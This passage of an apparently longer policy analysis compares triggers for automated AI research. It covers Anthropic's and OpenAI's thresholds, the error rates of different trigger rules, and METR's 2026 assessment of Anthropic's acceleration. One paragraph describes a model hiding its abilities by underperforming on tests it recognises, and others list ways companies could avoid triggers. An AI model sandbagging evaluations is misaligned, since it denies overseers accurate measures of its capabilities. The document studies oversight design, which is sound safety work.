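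More labour alone might not be enough to meet OpenAI's pace clause. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is 0.7, lower than the table assumes, even unlimited labour could make algorithms improve only five times as fast. If algorithms supply half of normal progress, the overall pace could then not exceed three times normal without more chips.

### The criticism of OpenAI's Critical level

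A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the Critical level comes too late and that nobody can measure it. The post argues that the replacement clause fails as a warning, because an agent that meets it is already better at AI research than the best people. The pace clause requires a fivefold speedup for "several months". If that means six months, the company will have made 30 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the clause takes effect, which the post rounds up to about three years. The total would be higher if the speedup kept growing.

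This is a strong objection, because Critical is the only level at which OpenAI's framework calls for a halt. But OpenAI intends High to be the early warning, a point by which it should have made significant progress on the security and safety research it will need later. However, High can arrive long before Critical, and the framework has no intermediate level to show how much time is left.

The argument about measurement is partly right. OpenAI gives o1 to o3 as an example of a generation of improvement and four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies a baseline of about 20 weeks. But it doesn't explain how to tell whether two later models are as far apart as o1 and o3. It also gives no test for a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which could mean anything from an agent that wins at benchmarks to one that runs a laboratory.

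The post also cites Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly pretraining algorithms improve, which has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, a factor of about 3.2. That range could hide a doubling but not a fivefold speedup, so on this trend the objection is more serious for Anthropic's threshold than for OpenAI's. The post's stronger point is that many recent gains come from later stages of training, where measurements are less precise.

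OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the threshold. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to the post, the GPT-5.5 system card listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), but none for self-improvement.

As a replacement, the post proposes a halt when an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon has reached two months. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept. The post calls the figure somewhat arbitrary and possibly too permissive, but it would be fixed in advance.

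A single number from an independent tester would be much easier to check than "superhuman", but two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, and METR would probably have to rely on estimated human times for tasks that long. The threshold also depends on whether "two months" means working time or calendar time. At the post's doubling time of three and a half months, going from a 16-hour horizon to 330 hours takes about 15 months, while reaching the roughly 1,460 hours in two calendar months takes nearly 23. A model could also pass on coding tasks that a program can score while remaining bad at the research that goes into a conference paper.

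### Either, both or in stages

Anthropic's threshold, OpenAI's Critical level and Davidson's proposal are all triggered when either condition is met. A government could instead require both conditions, or respond mildly when one is met and severely when both are. The best choice depends on how often each test is wrong and how serious each mistake would be.

Suppose a government has one replacement test and one uplift test. Each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm when there is no dangerous acceleration, and a 30% chance of missing it when there is. Under the staged rule, a positive result on either test leads to an inspection, and the inspectors, who are right 90% of the time, decide whether to order a pause. If all these errors are independent, the rules compare as follows.

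| Rule for a pause | False alarms | Misses | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either test | 19% | 9% | When the earlier test is met |
| Both tests | 1% | 51% | When the later test is met |
| Either test, then an inspection | 1.9% | 18% | After the earlier test and the inspection |

The "both" rule almost never pauses a company without cause, but it misses half of the dangerous cases and would be slow to take effect. In the earlier example, an agent passed a test in January, and evidence of a faster pace took more than a year to confirm. An "either" rule would have taken effect in January, but the "both" rule would not have done so until the confirmation, by which time the company might have trained several more models.

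Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on the response the trigger requires. If one case in ten is dangerous, the "either" rule has the lower expected harm when a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. That assumption is easy to accept when the response is a confidential report, since an unnecessary report takes a few weeks of staff time. It is harder to accept when the response is a pause, which could make a company lose its lead.

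The staged rule causes nearly as few unnecessary pauses as the "both" rule and misses far fewer dangerous cases, which makes it the most attractive of the three. But this advantage depends on the inspectors being accurate. If they were right only half the time, the rule would miss more than half of the dangerous cases.

Real errors are also unlikely to be independent, because both tests rely on the same company for evidence. A company that hid its best model from the testers would probably set off neither test. A second test adds less when its errors overlap more with those of the first.

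An "either" rule also misses a lot of coding automation if both of its conditions are very demanding. In the earlier calculation, a tenfold speedup in coding raised the pace of progress by only about 28%. A laboratory with that speedup, and with agents that still needed correction, would meet neither part of Anthropic's threshold. That may suit a policy about extreme acceleration, but a government that wanted to know when coding automation had begun would need a lower threshold.

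Anthropic's pace clause is a "both" rule because it requires a doubling and a plausible link to automation. Davidson's version is more flexible, accepting a shorter record of fast progress if there is strong evidence that AI is the cause. If the cause is unclear, the company should pause at least temporarily while it finds out. This places the burden of uncertainty on the company, which has the best evidence and the most reason to delay an answer.

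### Ways to stay under a trigger

The simplest way to avoid a replacement trigger is to keep a person in the process. A nominal sign-off can avoid a rule about what AI is doing, but not a rule about what it could do. Anthropic's replacement clause is about ability, so a model with that ability would meet it even if Anthropic's researchers approved every experiment. The same policy also has a reporting rule based on use, which requires regular risk reports to cover certain internal models, including at least those Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A person who clicked "approve" once a day could arguably take a model out of that category, although Anthropic might have to report it for other reasons. Comparing the team with the agent alone would show whether the approval had any effect.

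A company could avoid a trigger that has a cost limit by choosing how it counts the agent's cost. Suppose a researcher costs $8,000 a week, and the chips and electricity for an agent that can do the same job cost $30,000. The agent is within Anthropic's limit of five times the human cost, but it would exceed that limit at the price an outside customer would pay, perhaps $60,000. A company could also push the cost over the limit by running the agent at its most expensive setting. The rule should use the company's own cost at the cheapest setting that does the job.

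Uplift triggers depend more on the baseline. For example, the pace of progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index almost doubled in April 2024, with little help from agents. If the earlier pace is 1 and the later pace is 2, a twofold threshold is met at 2, with hardly any automation, when measured from the earlier period, but only at 4 when measured from the later one.

Anthropic's use of the fastest extended period prevents the first kind of false alarm, but it makes the threshold harder to reach. An extended period has to cover at least three generations of models during which AI made no significant contribution to R&D, and Anthropic decides when that contribution became significant. If it counted 2025 as a year without much help from AI, and progress that year was fast, the threshold would go up. Fixing the baseline years and publishing the figures in advance would remove most of Anthropic's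 discretion over the threshold.

A company can also attribute its acceleration to something else, such as the extra chips for experiments that Tadepalli expects companies to buy when their researchers speed up. Anthropic's clause partly guards against this because it requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible, not proven.

Withholding evidence undermines both definitions. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a risk report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and the public version leaves out important information. But Anthropic decides whether the model is past the threshold, and its leaders, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that oversees the company) decide whether the omissions matter. If the company wrongly concludes that a model falls short of the threshold, the requirement doesn't apply. The main check is that the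 trust can request an external review anyway. During a review, Anthropic may withhold information from the reviewers only for legal reasons, and it asks for their public comments within 30 days.

The model could also hide its abilities by underperforming on tests it recognises, even if no one at the company intended this. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, as Mowshowitz notes. OpenAI's framework calls for tests that overcome such underperformance or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Uplift measures are less vulnerable to this, because a model that underperformed in everyday work would also be less useful to researchers.

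Finally, the company can change the rule, and all three proposals make some allowance for competition. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable protection, provided that it acknowledges this publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully. Davidson would let a company exceed a limit on development speed if keeping to it meant falling behind a less careful rival. Anthropic's strongest commitment, to delay development until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained, applies when it has a clear lead. These exceptions are understandable, since a careful company that stops alone may lose its influence, but they make the thresholds least binding when several companies are accelerating at once.

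### What governments have defined

A government could apply the same trigger to every company, which would reduce the need for the exceptions for competition. No government measure discussed here yet defines a trigger precisely enough for that.

The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to combining the two definitions. Its phrase "materially accelerate or automate" covers both, and meeting either one is enough to trigger a response. That rule is justified because the Act requires only a report. However, the Act does not set a numerical threshold for acceleration or list the work that must be automated. The Institute for Progress recommendations deal mainly with the response rather than the condition that should trigger it.

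Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under a White House accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These commitments are voluntary. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are unfinished and due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could check a company's automation against them only if the standards included a threshold for it.

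The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is far more severe. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A list of traits resembles a replacement trigger more than an uplift trigger, because an inspector can look for traits in a system without measuring what its users produce. Reason magazine objected that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement can mean any degree of the process, as it does in Ord's usage, so this ban would also need a threshold.

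Some Californian nonprofits have instead sued seven legal entities from five groups of AI developers, according to EconoTimes. Their complaint asks for limits that include a ban on AI systems "autonomously conducting or directing research" into more capable ones. This ban applies the replacement definition to how AI is used, so a company might try to satisfy it with a nominal human sign-off. It would also let laboratory B carry on, because people there still direct the research.

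Existing laws rely partly on the amount of computing power used in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, depends on legal compute thresholds, unlike the company's own framework. Such thresholds are easy to apply but are a poor guide to automation. The size of a training run is a weak indicator of a model's abilities, as Kaplan's account of the Claude models showed, and does not indicate how a company uses the model in its own research.

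The companies have begun to ask for common rules. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) called for common measurements and ways of reporting incidents. OpenAI has also promised to push for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. An AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes a later proposal for a series of shared limits, each of which a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI did not specify the exact limits, but it suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity could help show how fast models are improving, but an automation trigger would still need evidence of how much of the improvement came from AI.

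## The 2026 assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D was tested in 2026, unlike the governments' proposals. In February the company argued that the risk from automated R&D was very low. In August it estimated the speedup from AI at just under a factor of two, and in November it told investors that it had met the threshold. METR reviewed the February and August reports and spent eleven weeks measuring how much faster Anthropic's models were improving.

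### The February report

Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. Much of the evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model.

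METR published its review in May and concluded that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. Only 20 people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and METR had found in its own research that people are bad at judging how much they gain from AI. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that can matter when each answer is 5% of the total.

METR's objection to the argument itself matters more for the choice of trigger. Anthropic had reasoned mostly about replacement, and METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Anthropic's reasoning would also have cleared laboratory B, whose agents still need correction.

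METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A company can't wait for such evidence when deciding whether to let its researchers use a new model. METR asked Anthropic for larger and better surveys, and for indicators that would change earlier.

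### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. The case for low risk therefore depended more on how much AI was speeding up research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

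*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. From the private figures, METR calculated that the speedup behind one leading indicator was 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

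METR was right about this. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the error in any measurement of acceleration so far. Readers of the public report would have assumed that the company was some way from the threshold, when according to the private report it couldn't tell whether it had crossed it. A trigger should specify what a company must do when its estimate is within the measurement error of the threshold.

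The public statement was also somewhat unclear about what had not yet doubled. Benzinga and Brinsa report it as being about the speed of research, but the threshold in Anthropic's policy is about how fast capabilities improve, which is harder to double.

Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. METR reviewed the section on automated R&D anyway, as part of its wider investigation. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

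In September METR also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. Such a test helps with a replacement trigger, but it can't show how quickly a company's models are improving. Outsiders could look for that in the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system cards gave a speedup of 1.5x or more for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x for a Haiku model.

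### Eleven weeks of access

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic shared measurements from both main stages of training, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

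METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it measured how fast Anthropic was progressing but did not test whether an agent could replace a researcher.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

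| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement, including private evidence | About 2x |

The threshold of two is well inside the confidence interval, so these figures are not strong evidence that the pace had doubled or that it had not. The result of the test therefore depends on whether the rule requires strong evidence of doubling to take effect or strong evidence against doubling for work to continue, which a threshold of "2x" doesn't specify.

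### The index and the baseline

The benchmark scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Such an index has to compare models that took different tests, so it estimates test difficulty and model ability at the same time.

The estimate is weakest in how it rates the difficulty of the hardest tests. If only the newest models can pass a test, there are few results to show whether it is slightly or much harder than the previous one. An index that rates it as much harder will show faster recent progress. METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed and got speedups from 1.1x to 2.9x. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The narrower confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

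Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4x. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case 1.9x is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison makes its progress look slower than it is. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

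METR placed the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones by using the day each became available to most Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the trend. Unlike a single jump, a steeper trend moves a company further ahead every month. Including the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

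The choice of baseline affects the figure in both directions. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which may make the later acceleration look larger than it was. But the baseline includes most of 2025, when agents were already writing more of Anthropic's code. If the agents sped up research that year, the comparison understates AI's total effect.

METR's baseline starts one month before the 90% acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. If Anthropic followed the industry's trend, a pace of 1.9 times the baseline would be about 3.6 times the pace before April 2024. Automated research contributed little to the 2024 acceleration, so METR's baseline suits an automation trigger better than an earlier one would.

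Anthropic's policy uses yet another baseline, the fastest extended period without much help from AI. If progress in that period was 20% faster than the average for METR's baseline, METR's 1.9x would be about 1.6x by the policy's measure. METR's estimate alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic had met its threshold.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain.

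In interviews, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup was due to AI. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

The 12x speedup that staff reported in October was the average from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

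If the effects add up, an 80% share means that AI contributes 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in a pace of 1.9 times normal, and everything else contributes 0.18. AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x, which is less than double. However, Anthropic's clause requires AI to cause only a plausible and substantial part of the doubling.

Tadepalli disputes the 80% on the grounds that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is a different use of chips. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

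labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If a company increases both inputs by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% figure puts AI's share of the acceleration at 44%, enough to raise the pace to about 1.4x.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic could expand its experiments that much. Extra chips may cost more than the ones a company already has, or the company may have to take them from training or from paying customers. If Anthropic expanded its experiment compute less, AI's share would be higher.

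It is also unclear how to count the additional chips. Anthropic would have had less reason to buy them without AI, so AI is an indirect cause of the progress they produce. For an early warning, it makes sense to count that progress as caused by AI. The division between chips and AI matters more for choosing a response, because a limit on experiment compute would slow the acceleration more if chips are responsible for much of it. Tadepalli favours regulation of that kind.

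### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

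The redactions cover some of the most disputed points. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing. The clause depends on both the benchmark analysis and this attribution, but readers can check the benchmark analysis more easily.

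METR describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations, and says that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

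That concern is reasonable because publishing a method for faster AI research could spread the acceleration the threshold is meant to warn about. It justifies keeping the details from competitors, but not from a regulator. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

### Whether Anthropic had met its threshold

Anthropic disclosed on 2 November, in the prospectus for its planned public share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, adds that the company had not found any current model to be past the threshold and was still assessing the data.

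METR published its assessment three days later. Cotra read it alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold, because progress had roughly doubled and AI was plausibly responsible.

Anthropic soon reached a similar conclusion on different grounds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company amended the prospectus again on 10 November to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

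Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. However, they show a problem with the rule. The pace of progress describes a company over months and depends on its researchers, chips and several generations of models, so it is hard to say what it would mean for one model to meet a condition about that pace.

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review for models past the threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has, the requirement may not yet apply. A trigger based on the pace of progress should therefore apply its requirements to the company.

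Most of the remaining doubts are about the evidence for a doubling. Lorica considers METR's central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on more complex work may be slower. Even for such tasks, results can depend on the benchmark. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the time reasoning models arrived, three of its metrics showed one and a fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, did not. Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has accelerated and disputes only the cause.

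### How forecasters responded

The assessment surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x that year.

Mowshowitz puts the measured speedup several months ahead of the timeline in the AI 2027 scenario. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is much sooner than most outside researchers had projected, including the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027. The project had published an update to its forecasts by 12 November.

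In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reports becoming much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI R&D, because AI was already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He became only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, and felt less sure of this than the AI Futures Project seemed to be in its update.

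The second conclusion depends on whether a shortage of experiment compute will eventually hold research back. Davidson argues that the doubling rules out the strongest version of this idea, in which more labour is nearly useless without more chips, because growth in labour had sped up while growth in computing power had not. Tadepalli's objection weakens this argument, because if Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, the doubling doesn't show what labour can do without them. Either way, Davidson thinks a shortage of chips could still slow progress later.

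Cotra's extrapolation and Davidson's change of mind both rely on METR's result, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation of it. If the true acceleration were 1.3x, which would not have surprised METR, both would lose much of their support.

### What each definition would have signalled

A government that had set triggers for Anthropic at the start of 2026 would have received very different warnings from them.

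| Trigger | When evidence appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff say they produce at least twice as much with AI | March 2026 | Met, with a median of about 4x |
| Labour uplift reaches 2x, inferred from the amount of code | July 2026 | Met according to Kwa, but others at METR disagreed |
| AI leads a quarter of AI R&D | August 2026 | Met, at 26% |
| Anthropic's private estimate of the speedup reaches 2x | August 2026 | Too close to call |
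| Outside evaluators find that the pace has doubled | 5 November 2026 | Probably met, with wide uncertainty |
| Anthropic declares that it has met its pace threshold | 10 November 2026 | Met, based partly on expected models |
| AI can replace all of Anthropic's research staff | None by early December 2026 | No report that it has been met |

The staff survey would have given the earliest warning, eight months before Anthropic's declaration. It might have been a false alarm, because Redwood Research guessed that the true labour uplift from Mythos Preview was only about 1.55x. Kwa put it above 2x in July, before the August report and without access to private data, but had to assume that new code was as valuable as old code. A government could have cited either figure to justify inspecting the company, but neither was strong enough to justify a pause.

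The inspection would have been useful. Anthropic's private estimate of the acceleration was close to two by August, but the public did not learn this until November. An inspector with the right to read the private report would have known almost three months earlier.

A strict replacement trigger would have given no warning in August, because none of Anthropic's AI R&D was fully autonomous then. Brinsa describes METR's assessment as mainly an account of AI helping people do research, although staff reported early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. The researcher who credited hiring with much of the speedup evidently thought additional people were still very useful.

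This evidence does not fully settle whether Anthropic had met its replacement clause, which is about what models *could* do. Records of how staff use Claude can't show whether it could do the work without them, and METR did not try the unreleased models. Testing those models on whole research projects would give better evidence. Anthropic also told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. A trigger based on how the company used Claude might therefore never be met, even if Claude had the necessary capabilities.

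Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If this is right, Anthropic would meet a strict replacement trigger about a year after declaring that its pace of progress had doubled.
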